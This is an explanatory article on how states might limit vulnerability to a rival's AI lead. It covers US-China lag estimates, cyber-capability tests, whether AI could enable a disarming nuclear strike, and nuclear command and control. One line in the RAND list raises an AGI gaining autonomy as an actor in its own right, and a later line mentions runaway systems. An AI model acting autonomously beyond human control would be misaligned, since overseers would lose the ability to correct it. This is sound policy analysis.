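# Strategies for limiting vulnerability if a rival gains a major AI lead

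## What would it mean for a rival to gain a major AI lead?

An AI lead is an advantage in artificial intelligence, or in its military and economic use, large enough to change what one state can do to another. Defence analysts began to study the idea seriously in the mid-2020s, as AI models became able to write software, find flaws in existing software and carry out research tasks with little help. They worry most that one country might get far ahead of the rest in developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most important intellectual tasks at or above human level. Superintelligence is the stage beyond AGI, at which AI is vastly better than humans at nearly all such tasks.

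A state that fears a rival's lead can toughen its systems and prepare to recover from attack. It can also threaten retaliation, threaten to sabotage the rival's AI projects, race to catch up, or negotiate limits. How well these strategies work depends on the kind of lead the rival has. Most writing on the subject is American and is about the risk to the United States, usually from China, even though the United States is ahead on most current measures.

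### Four kinds of lead

A country can be ahead in the quality of its best models, in the computing power ("compute") that trains and runs them, in how widely its economy uses AI, or in the AI-enabled weapons, sensors and command systems that its forces have in service. These advantages reinforce one another, but a country can have some without the others.

Analysts usually express a lead in AI models as a time lag. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the engineer Sebastian Raschka takes a model whose weights anyone can download and finds the earliest publicly available closed model that scored at least as well on a fixed version of one index. The lag is the number of days between their release dates. Since the strongest downloadable models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American, the lag is a fair proxy for the gap between the countries. According to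 HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of the work, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot matched a model that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because a month had passed without a better downloadable model.

Other estimates are higher. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the lag at about six and a half months across dozens of tests. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution estimates six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Ahmed (2026) expects in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months as American restrictions start to have an effect. Raschka can also count only released models, and a government that fears surprise cares more about its rival's unreleased ones.

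The estimated lag also depends on the skill being tested. *Open-weight models*, from the forecasting and data group Epoch AI, put the overall lag at four months in May 2026 and the cybersecurity lag at six to seven months in October. CAISI (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found the opposite pattern. It judged GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, to be level overall with an American model from the previous December and level in cyber skills with one from February. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), estimated a cyber gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

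A lead of only a few months can still mean a large difference in capability. In July 2026 two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They switched off the American models' safeguards to compare raw ability. The scores below come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

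| Test | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on developing attacks from known browser flaws | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Tasks that ended in full control of the target, out of 41 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average steps completed in a 32-step simulated network intrusion | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

On the hardest task, a lag of roughly half a year meant never succeeding instead of succeeding about half the time. The trailing country may well be able to do the same thing half a year later, but until then it lacks the capability entirely, rather than having a weaker version of it.

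The American margin is much wider in computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That ratio of about seven to one is also Wang's figure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts by owner rather than by location, and gives Chinese companies just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025. 80,000 Hours puts the American advantage at 16 to one.

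These ratios are uncertain because much of the compute behind Chinese models is hard to observe. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025 (plausible range 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of the country's total. Chinese developers also rent compute abroad, which an American rule has restricted since 19 November 2026. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), a person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that losing all overseas compute could stretch the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. Domestic chips cannot yet replace that compute, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Compute gives some indication of next year's models but is a poor guide to this year's,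 since Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier with a small fraction of the hardware. American companies attribute part of this performance to distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, but Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's gains.

The American lead is hardest to find in economic use. OpenRouter is a marketplace that routes developers' requests to hundreds of models. In August 2026 Mozilla counted seven Chinese-built models among its ten most used, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The Chinese share of companies' usage there rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. However, OpenRouter serves developers, who care a lot about price. Some of this traffic runs on American hardware. Bresnick (2026),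 in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. The American lead is clearer in revenue. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. The ranking may differ again in factories and robotics, and Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, sees the contest moving there from benchmark scores.

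Outsiders cannot measure the lead in fielded military capability in months, because armed forces hide how well their systems work. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes only that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for both defence and offence, which is also true of America's. The fall of France in 1940 gives some reason not to infer this lead from the other three. France had about as many tanks as Germany, many of them better armoured, but lost in six weeks to an army that had organised its tanks, radios and aircraft to fight together. A state that uses last year's model throughout its forces may gain more than one that has a better model but has not fielded it.

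The United States and China are far ahead of every other country in AI, so it matters little to most other countries which of the two is ahead. Russia and North Korea already face a rival with a major AI lead.

### From a lead to vulnerability

An AI lead makes another state vulnerable only if the leader completes several steps. First, its AI needs a capability that matters, such as finding unknown flaws in software. Engineers and officers then have to turn that capability into an application, such as a tool for attacking particular networks or a way to pick out missile launchers in satellite images. The armed forces have to field it, which takes trained people, large amounts of equipment, access to the targets and some confidence that it works outside the laboratory. Finally, the government has to use it, either to attack or to coerce another state with a threat that it believes and can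 avoid by giving in.

A rival could fail at any step between gaining an AI lead and using it to coerce others. The British and American tests, for example, simulated an intrusion with no active defenders, so a high score shows capability but is little evidence that a country could use it in real operations. Coercion is also difficult because a government that reveals a cyber weapon to make its threat believable shows the victim what to repair.

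The time a rival needs to turn its lead into a weapon matters as much as the size of the lead. If a rival is six months ahead in models but needs two years to build and field a weapon, the trailing state will have an equivalent model long before the weapon arrives, and can use it for defence. A short lead becomes dangerous if the rival can build and field weapons very quickly, or if the lead compounds because AI speeds up AI research.

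Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that works closely with the Pentagon, gave a US Senate subcommittee an example of the fast case in March 2025. Suppose a company announced that its next model could supply the equivalent of one million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans. What would the government do? Mitre and his RAND colleague Joel Predd had sorted the dangers of AGI into five problems, which Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, set out for the senators:

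1. AGI might produce a wonder weapon, a sudden capability that gives its owner a decisive military edge. The owner would then have a first-mover advantage, a lasting gain that goes to whoever gets there first. Mitre's example is a tool so good at finding holes in an enemy's cyber defences that it allows a "splendid" first strike, one that leaves the victim unable to answer.
2. AGI might shift the balance of power more broadly as armed forces adopt it at scale. It could change the contest between hiding and finding, between precision and mass, or between centralised and decentralised command.
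3. AGI might become a "malicious mentor" that explains to non-experts how to develop dangerous weapons.
4. An AGI might gain enough autonomy to count as an actor in its own right.
5. The race for AGI might itself bring on a war, as the quest for superiority raises tensions.

A rival's lead directly affects the risks from wonder weapons, shifts in power and racing. Malicious mentors and runaway systems can come from any laboratory, including one's own, so a state would still face both even if it closed the gap completely.

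The danger of a wonder weapon depends above all on whether it can neutralise the victim's nuclear deterrent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two tiers of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents stayed intact, using weapons such as next-generation drones or a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also upset the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the owner's mercy. The paper's examples are sensors that expose missile submarines at sea, AI that locates every mobile launcher on land, and missile defences good enough to stop any retaliation.

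The distinction between subnuclear dominance and a strategic monopoly matters most to states with nuclear weapons. Under subnuclear dominance, China or Russia could still turn to their nuclear weapons as a last resort, which would put some limit on what the leader could demand. A country with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector would have no such limit, so the two tiers would look much the same to it. There is also little agreement that AI could ever give a state a strategic monopoly, even with a very long lead.

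### Strategic stability

Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack, separates the two tiers. A state gets it by making its weapons hard to find or destroy, typically by putting some in submarines or on mobile launchers, and by keeping its leaders able to give the order. A disarming first strike is an attack that removes this ability. When both sides can retaliate, neither gains much by striking first, which is the core of what theorists call strategic stability. The term covers both crisis stability, in which neither side has a strong reason to strike first when a confrontation turns dangerous, and arms-race stability, in which neither has a strong reason to build up weapons quickly in peacetime.

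In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of how crisis stability fails. A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But the advantage of shooting first is enough to start a fight, because each may shoot if he thinks the other is about to, or if he thinks the other expects him to.

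A simple calculation captures much of this. Suppose a government in a crisis believes with probability *p* that its enemy is about to attack. If it waits and the attack comes, it suffers a loss of *H*. If it strikes first it suffers a smaller loss, *h*, from whatever weapons the enemy has left. Peace costs nothing. Waiting then costs *pH* on average and striking costs *h*, so striking looks better once

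*p* > *h* / *H*.

If both sides have secure forces, striking first does little to reduce a country's losses. With *H* at 100 and *h* at 90, a government would have to be more than 90% sure of an attack before it struck. If AI lets one side find and destroy most of the other's missiles, so that its *h* falls to 30, it need only be just over 30% sure. The trailing government can make the same calculation, so it has more reason to fear an attack and to ready its forces or fire early. The leading government sees those preparations and grows more suspicious. The model leaves out a great deal, including the horror of nuclear war, which has held governments back at much worse odds, but it shows why an advantage can endanger the side that holds it.

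Arms-race stability suffers in a similar way. A state that expects its rival to be able to find half of its launchers in ten years has good reason to start building twice as many now.

The leading and trailing states can each discourage an attack in two ways. Deterrence by denial makes the attack unlikely to succeed, for instance by concealing the target or building spares. Deterrence by punishment leaves the target exposed and relies on the threat of severe retaliation. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller applies both to a country that wants to protect its AGI projects from a frightened rival. He notes that punishment works badly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish.

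The frightened rival would be considering a preventive attack, one meant to stop an opponent from becoming stronger later. A pre-emptive attack, by contrast, responds to an attack that seems imminent, as in Schelling's hallway. The difference matters for AI because a growing lead can tempt the trailing state to attack preventively even when there is no crisis and nobody else is about to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China had tested a bomb.

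### Belief in a lead

Governments act on what they believe, and they can be badly wrong. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, many American officials and politicians believed that the Soviets would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, far more than the United States. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960 and, once in office, sped up American missile programmes. In September 1961 the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States had been ahead all along, but the build-up that the mistake had encouraged continued.

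Mueller makes the same point about AGI. Even if a disarming strike with AI is technically infeasible, a government that fears its rival is close to being able to launch one may attack to prevent it. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when states know little about one another's progress. Benchmarks reduce this uncertainty somewhat, but only for models that testers can access and for the first step toward a weapon.

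American officials mostly describe the US lead in AI as narrow and easily lost. The White House titled its AI plan "Winning the Race". David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that when Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, Sacks took it as proof that America could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation. Within a week, the White House had raised the possibility of sanctions and of banning American companies from using Chinese models.

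In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the US would need to be. Nobody had a clear answer, and US policies imply that a larger lead is always better. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, thinks the fear no longer reflects test results. Tests have put China months behind all year, yet Americans still describe it as catching up or even winning, often because of its ambitions or resources.

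Chinese leaders' views are harder to establish. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping told colleagues to face up to China's gap with the leading countries in AI and redouble their efforts, so China's top leaders seem to think it is behind. Much of Beijing's published policy since then has been about using AI across the economy, and some Western analysts conclude that China is not really trying for AGI. The Wire China calls that a misconception, citing the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Public documents can't settle the question, because a government that wanted AGI for military reasons would have little reason to announce it. They are consistent with a dangerous situation in which Washington fears losing its lead while Beijing already sees that lead as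 a threat.

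## Could an AI lead let one state disarm another's nuclear forces?

A disarming strike is the worst use a rival could make of an AI lead, so every strategy for living with that lead has to allow for one. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AI is unlikely to make such a strike possible against a state that takes proper care of its forces. Govind Pimpale, who works on AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, disagrees in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). He thinks AI could make military hardware so cheap by the mid-2030s that a leading state could build it faster than its rival could respond.

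In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to disarm a nuclear state. An attacker could find and destroy all the weapons, disable the command network that carries the order to fire, or shoot down whatever the victim launched. The attacker would probably combine these methods, since each could make up for failures in the others.

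The United States spreads its nuclear weapons among underground silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also have road-mobile launchers, large trucks that carry a missile, and Britain relies on submarines alone. The silos are in known locations, so an accurate attack could destroy the missiles in them unless their owner launched the missiles before the attack landed. The ability to retaliate therefore depends mostly on submarines and mobile launchers.

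### Finding the submarines and launchers

Submarines are the harder of the two to find. One on patrol may be anywhere in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one could still face devastating retaliation.

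AI could help find submarines by combining signals that mean little on their own, such as faint sounds, small disturbances in the local magnetic field and slight surface wakes. It could also steer underwater drones that follow a submarine after it is found. But it can't make the signals stronger. A submarine's magnetic disturbance weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor twice as far away picks up a signal only an eighth as strong.

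A country can make its submarines harder to find by adding false signals, for example by playing recordings of a submarine underwater, or it can keep them in waters that its own navy controls. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, where no enemy navy could hunt them.

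Experts disagree about whether advances in detection will make nuclear forces vulnerable. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the New START treaty for the United States, warns in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) that new sensors and big-data analysis may expose both submarines and mobile missiles, so that states could no longer be sure of their ability to retaliate.

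The Cold War offers some support for each view. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy often succeeded in tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt, which shows that a country's submarines can remain vulnerable for years even when it has strong reasons to protect them. But the United States never came close to being sure it could destroy every Soviet weapon, because even when it could track most of the submarines, it would still have had to destroy the rest and the missiles on land.

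AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and software can learn to recognize launchers from photographs of Chinese military parades. Even a rough location would help, because in most unclassified models the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, and a smaller area requires fewer warheads.

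Most countermeasures to this are cheap. The defender can hang netting over roads, build decoy trucks, drive the real ones faster or move them under thick cloud. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of his argument, Pimpale accepts that such measures are low-tech and could be in place within months. He thinks the attacker would then turn to more exotic sensors, forcing the defender to build expensive tunnels.

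Pimpale also points out that a surprise attack would avoid much of this difficulty. In peacetime, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons whose locations are known, and most countries keep only some of their submarines at sea. An attacker that struck without warning might have to find only a few submarines at sea. A government worried about this can remove the weakness without any AI of its own by sending more launchers and submarines out on patrol. That costs money, and moving nuclear weapons more often makes accidents more likely.

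### The limits of sensor fusion

In *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023), RAND researcher Edward Geist offers a more general reason to doubt that AI could find everything. He focuses on sensor fusion, which means combining reports from many sensors into one picture of what is where. Lin (2025), reviewing the book in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, explains that Geist's argument has two independent parts.

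Sensors break, and enemies plant false information. When reports conflict, an analyst needs some theory about which ones to ignore. More data can't settle the matter, because the new data may be just as unreliable as the old.

The second part comes from computational complexity, the study of how much computing a problem needs as it grows. Suppose a satellite photographs ten identical trucks, then photographs ten trucks again an hour later. There are about 3.6 million ways to match the trucks in the two pictures. A third picture raises the number to about 13 trillion. With two pictures, software can find the best match quickly without trying every possibility. With three or more, no known method is both fast and certain to find the best match. Geist thinks the full military problem, with thousands of objects and many kinds of sensor, could take far longer to solve than any attacker could wait.

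There are good objections to this argument. Lin notes that the mathematical result applies to the worst case and that real battlefields may usually be easier. Approximate solutions can also need much less computing than perfect ones. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, disputes the wider idea that complexity theory puts a low ceiling on AI, arguing that this view leaves out the extra resources an AI could use and the large gains that can come from a small advantage in intelligence. An attacker could also make the matching simple by having satellites photograph the trucks every few seconds, since each truck would barely move between pictures.

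The complexity argument leaves open that a search for launchers could succeed, but it shows that nobody can guarantee success. That is a serious problem here because an attacker that located 95% of an enemy's nuclear launchers could still lose several cities, whereas locating 95% of its tanks would be a major success. The defender can also deliberately create hard cases by adding decoys. It knows its own forces better than the attacker does, so it can test its tricks in simulations before using them. According to Lin, Geist expects AI to be most useful to the side that is hiding.

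### Disabling command and control

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors and links that warn of an attack and carry launch orders. American NC3 has more than 150 separate systems. AI might make it easier to track the mobile and airborne command posts among them. But some bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon even if an attacker knows where they are.

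Cyberattack is the more plausible way for AI to help, and also the hardest to assess from outside. Software that is very good at finding flaws might let an attacker blind warning sensors or block orders. Winter-Levy sees three obstacles:

- These are probably among the best-protected networks that a state has, with several backups running different software.
- The attacker would probably need to stay inside them for a long time, and a victim that discovered the intrusion might take it for the start of a war.
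- The attacker couldn't test its tools on the real networks. It would have to practise on a model, which would be only as good as its knowledge of a closely guarded secret.

Fearon recommends stricter air gaps, which means keeping the most important computers physically disconnected from outside networks. He would also protect radio messages with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. Air gaps don't always work, as when the computer worm Stuxnet reached machines that had no internet connection and damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. But Iran replaced the centrifuges, which supports Fearon's point that such damage is usually temporary. An attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the victim recovered.

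Even a complete break in communications might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the captain opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", for the same purpose. Winter-Levy describes it as automatic, but Pimpale writes that it only passed the power to launch to a bunker crew, and that Soviet planners rejected full automation as too dangerous.

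A cyberattack would therefore be most useful for gaining time. If it delayed retaliation by an hour, the attacker would have an hour to hunt down weapons it had missed. Fear of such an attack can also push governments into riskier launch procedures, whether or not the attack would work.

### Intercepting what survives

An attacker with good missile defences would not need to destroy every enemy weapon in its first strike, because it could intercept the few that survived. Today's defences are far from good enough. A missile takes roughly half an hour to fly from Russia or China to the United States, at about 20 times the speed of sound. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors for such missiles, each with a 55% chance of success. If those chances were independent, firing four at one missile would succeed about 96% of the time. At that rate, the 44 interceptors could cover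 about 11 missiles, assuming each missile carried a single warhead and no decoys.

AI could predict missile flight paths, help design lighter interceptors and learn to tell warheads from decoys. But it would need good data on the decoys to learn the difference, and their owner has a strong incentive to hide or falsify that data. Decoys are also much cheaper than interceptors.

Interceptors in orbit could avoid the decoys by hitting a missile in the first few minutes of flight, while its engine is still burning. But satellites keep moving, so only a small fraction are close to the launch site at any moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an online forum, estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to be sure of destroying one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. Pimpale imagines about 100,000 of them, at a cost of around $20 billion.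 If both figures are right, his fleet could stop about 60 such missiles launched together from one place, and fewer if the missiles burned their fuel faster. The fleet would be useless against Russia's full arsenal but might be enough against a few dozen weapons that had survived a first strike, which is all Pimpale claims for it.

Fearon adds that nuclear weapons don't have to arrive by missile. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. A desperate state might try to smuggle weapons into its enemy's territory in advance. Such methods would be harder to control than missiles, but an attacker would have to be confident of stopping them too.

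### How reliable would the attack have to be?

Fearon's main argument is that these difficulties add up. Thousands of machines and people would have to do the right thing at almost the same moment. An attacker could tolerate some small failures, but it could not rehearse the whole operation against the real target. Unlike an air traffic system, which a country can improve by running it every day, a disarming strike would happen only once, against an enemy doing everything it could to spoil it. Some choices are also impossible to predict. If a commander privately tosses a coin to decide where to send a launcher, no intelligence can reveal the destination beforehand.

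A simple example shows how demanding the task is. Suppose the victim has *n* launchers, and the attacker has the same independent chance *d* of destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is then

*d*ⁿ.

An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of 110 launchers has only a 33% chance of destroying them all. Raising the chance for each launcher to 99.9% raises the overall chance to 90%. To have a 99% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a chance of about 99.99% for each.

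| Chance of destroying each launcher | 1 launcher | 10 launchers | 110 launchers | 300 launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 35% | under 0.01% | close to 0 |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 33% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 74% |

Missile defence considerably improves the attacker's odds. If the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each launcher and a 90% chance of intercepting the missile from any launcher it misses, each launcher has only a one in a thousand chance of getting a missile through. The attacker's overall chance of stopping every missile then rises from 33% to 90%. Pimpale therefore regards missile defence as what makes the plan workable.

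But the assumption of independence is unrealistic, because some events would affect every launcher at once. These events could help either side. If the attacker had a 50% chance of silencing the command system for long enough to destroy all the surviving launchers, its chance of escaping retaliation would rise from 33% to about 67%. But if there was also a 5% chance that the plan leaked or that one type of decoy fooled the software everywhere, the attacker could never be more than 95% sure of success, however good its weapons were.

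A single failure that affected many strikes at once would also be much worse for the attacker than a few separate failures. If each strike had an independent 99% chance of success, the attacker would miss one launcher on average and almost never more than five. But if a leak gave the victim time to scatter its forces, dozens of launchers might survive.

### Could AI make the hardware cheap enough?

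Pimpale accepts that a disarming strike is nearly impossible now, but thinks the main obstacle is cost, because the satellites, drones and interceptors it would require mostly rely on existing technology. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which is the amount one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the ratio favours the attacker. AI could reverse this if it cut costs only for the leader.

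Pimpale predicts that AI will reduce the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold. His assumption about AI progress seems fairly safe. In his longer version, he expects AI to complete multi-day tasks alone in the early 2030s, but by late 2026 the best models could often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. It's less clear that better AI would make hardware ten times cheaper.

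Pimpale's evidence includes the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28–48% of their money on research and development, 21–22% on administration and sales, and 31–51% on production. If AI made everything except production free, their total costs would fall by a factor of two to just over three. To reach a factor of ten, they would also have to cut production costs by between two-thirds and four-fifths.

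Pimpale replies that many production costs are really engineering costs. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may be worth only a few thousand, because the maker has to recover design and testing costs from a small number of sales. This argument is fair for specialised equipment but applies less to the fleets he has in mind. A country that built 100,000 interceptors would spread its design costs very thinly even without AI. Most of the remaining cost would be for materials, factory work and rocket launches, where AI saves least unless robots also improve. Pimpale himself calls it an open question whether AI can greatly speed up mass production.

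His example also has a gap. To show the ratio reversing, he supposes that the price of an interceptor falls from $10 million to $100,000, a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut would bring it only to $1 million, the same as the missile, and the other side could still respond with decoys that cost much less than either.

His argument is stronger when the two countries differ greatly in wealth, since a rich country can afford a bad cost ratio between defence and offence. Winter-Levy mentions that the United States is considering a missile defence system that might cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, though certainly not Russia's. Even cutting the cost to a third would make such a system much easier to buy, and North Korea could hardly match the spending.

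### Would the victim have time to respond?

Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough AI lead would need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike. China would close today's gap of a few months long before then, so his scenario requires a much longer lead, or one that keeps growing as AI speeds up AI research. He thinks such growth is likely, and his argument depends more on it than on any particular weapon.

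Winter-Levy, too, thinks the danger depends on whether the attacker can build faster than the defender can adapt, and each side can do some things faster than others. The defender can put up nets and decoys within months, but Pimpale expects a new class of submarine to take at least five to seven years, even if AI does most of the design. The attacker might launch new satellites within a year or two.

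Much also depends on whether the threatened state can detect its rival's new capabilities. A rival could not hide 100,000 interceptors in orbit, but it could secretly improve the software it uses to analyse existing satellite images. A government might then not realise that its mobile launchers had become easy to find, which makes such improvements more dangerous than their size suggests. A cautious state would have to assume that its rival can already see more than it admits, and start hiding its launchers before it has proof.

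### Would a leader trust it?

A leader might not use a capability even if it works. Lalwani imagines officials telling the president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where every Chinese nuclear weapon is, and asks whether the president would believe them and launch hundreds of nuclear weapons on that basis. The system could never have been fully tested, and if it were wrong, the country might lose several cities.

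The history is mildly reassuring. The United States had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union did, and didn't use them to disarm its rival. In 2006 Keir Lieber and Daryl Press modelled a surprise American attack that destroyed Russia's whole arsenal, and warned that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending. They repeated the warning 17 years later, according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*. No American president has launched such an attack. Pimpale worries that more accurate weapons with smaller warheads could weaken this restraint, because they might cut the death toll from millions to tens of thousands.

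A partly trusted capability could still be dangerous in a crisis. On the earlier calculation, striking first looks better once the chance of an enemy attack exceeds *h* / *H*, the loss after striking divided by the loss after waiting. Suppose losses are proportional to the number of enemy launchers that survive to fire. With 110 launchers and a 99% chance of destroying each, an average of 1.1 survive, so the threshold falls to 1%. If the leader also sees a 10% chance that the whole plan fails and every launcher survives, the average rises to 12 and the threshold to 11%. That doubt makes a first strike far less attractive even though the weapons are equally good, but striking first would still look better to a leader who thought an enemy attack was more than 11% likely.

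Experts disagree about whether such partial success matters. Many academics think destroying 90% of an enemy's weapons makes little difference, since the remaining 10% would still cause a catastrophe. American policy has long been based on the opposite view, called damage limitation, that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. For governments that accept damage limitation, AI could change the decision whether to strike well before it made a complete disarming strike possible.

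Fearon thinks a planned attack without a preceding crisis is unlikely, because few leaders would see gains worth the risk. He worries more about mutual fear in a severe crisis, as in Schelling's story of an armed homeowner and burglar who may each shoot for fear that the other will shoot first. That seems right, and good intelligence about a rival's launchers could add to the fear even if nobody believed it was perfect.

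### Large and small arsenals

A small arsenal is much easier to destroy than a large one. If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, it has a 90% chance of destroying all ten that a small power might own. The number of separate hiding places matters more than the number of warheads. Britain normally keeps one missile submarine at sea, so an attacker that caught the others in port would have only one left to find. Alliances offset some of this vulnerability, since anyone who attacked Britain would also have to worry about American and French weapons.

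*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* ranks China as the hardest country for the United States to disarm because China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its defences, even though it has only about 600 warheads and Russia has thousands. The essay predicts that Russia, despite its large and varied arsenal, will weaken over time because it has very little AI. The smaller nuclear powers lack both China's AI industry and Russia's large arsenal. The ranking is speculative, and it probably underrates how much Russia can do with cheap, low-tech measures. It's more convincing about the small powers, which have fewer weapons to lose and less money to replace them.

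North Korea is the clearest example. Its leaders can't afford hundreds of extra launchers and would do better to hide the ones they have. If decoys and tunnels reduced an attacker's chance of destroying each of ten launchers from 99% to 90%, the chance of destroying all ten would fall from 90% to 35%. Without the decoys and tunnels, North Korea would need about 105 launchers in total to get the same result.

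## How can an AI lead destabilise nuclear command and control?

Nuclear weapons work as a deterrent only if the order to fire them can get through. A government that doubts its command system may therefore take dangerous precautions even when its missiles and submarines are well hidden. A rival's AI lead can create such doubts whether or not it makes a disarming strike possible.

### From warning to launch order

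The best-documented command system is the American one. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), follows it through an imagined first strike:

1. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the missiles' engines. Ground radars pick up the missiles later in their flight.
2. Officers judge whether the warning is real. They then connect the president, the defence secretary and senior commanders in a series of emergency conferences.
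3. The president chooses a response, usually from a set of prepared options, and confirms their identity with codes from a card.
4. The Pentagon's command centre turns the decision into a short encrypted message and sends it by several routes at once. One route uses aircraft that trail long antennas, because very low radio frequencies can reach submarines underwater.
5. Crews check that the message is authentic. At least two people have to act together, and most weapons also have an electronic lock that needs a code.

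American officials sum up the requirements for nuclear command and control as the "always/never" rule. The weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. It is hard to satisfy both requirements at once, because an extra code or a second key makes an unauthorised launch less likely but could also fail when the order is genuine.

Short warning times make this harder. Hays estimates that a country would have 15 to 30 minutes' warning of an intercontinental attack, but only a few minutes' warning of an attack from a nearby country or submarine. Suppose that confirming an attack takes five minutes, and that sending the order and launching take another five. Halving the warning from 30 minutes to 15 would then cut the president's time to decide from 20 minutes to five. India and Pakistan, which are neighbours, might have no time to decide.

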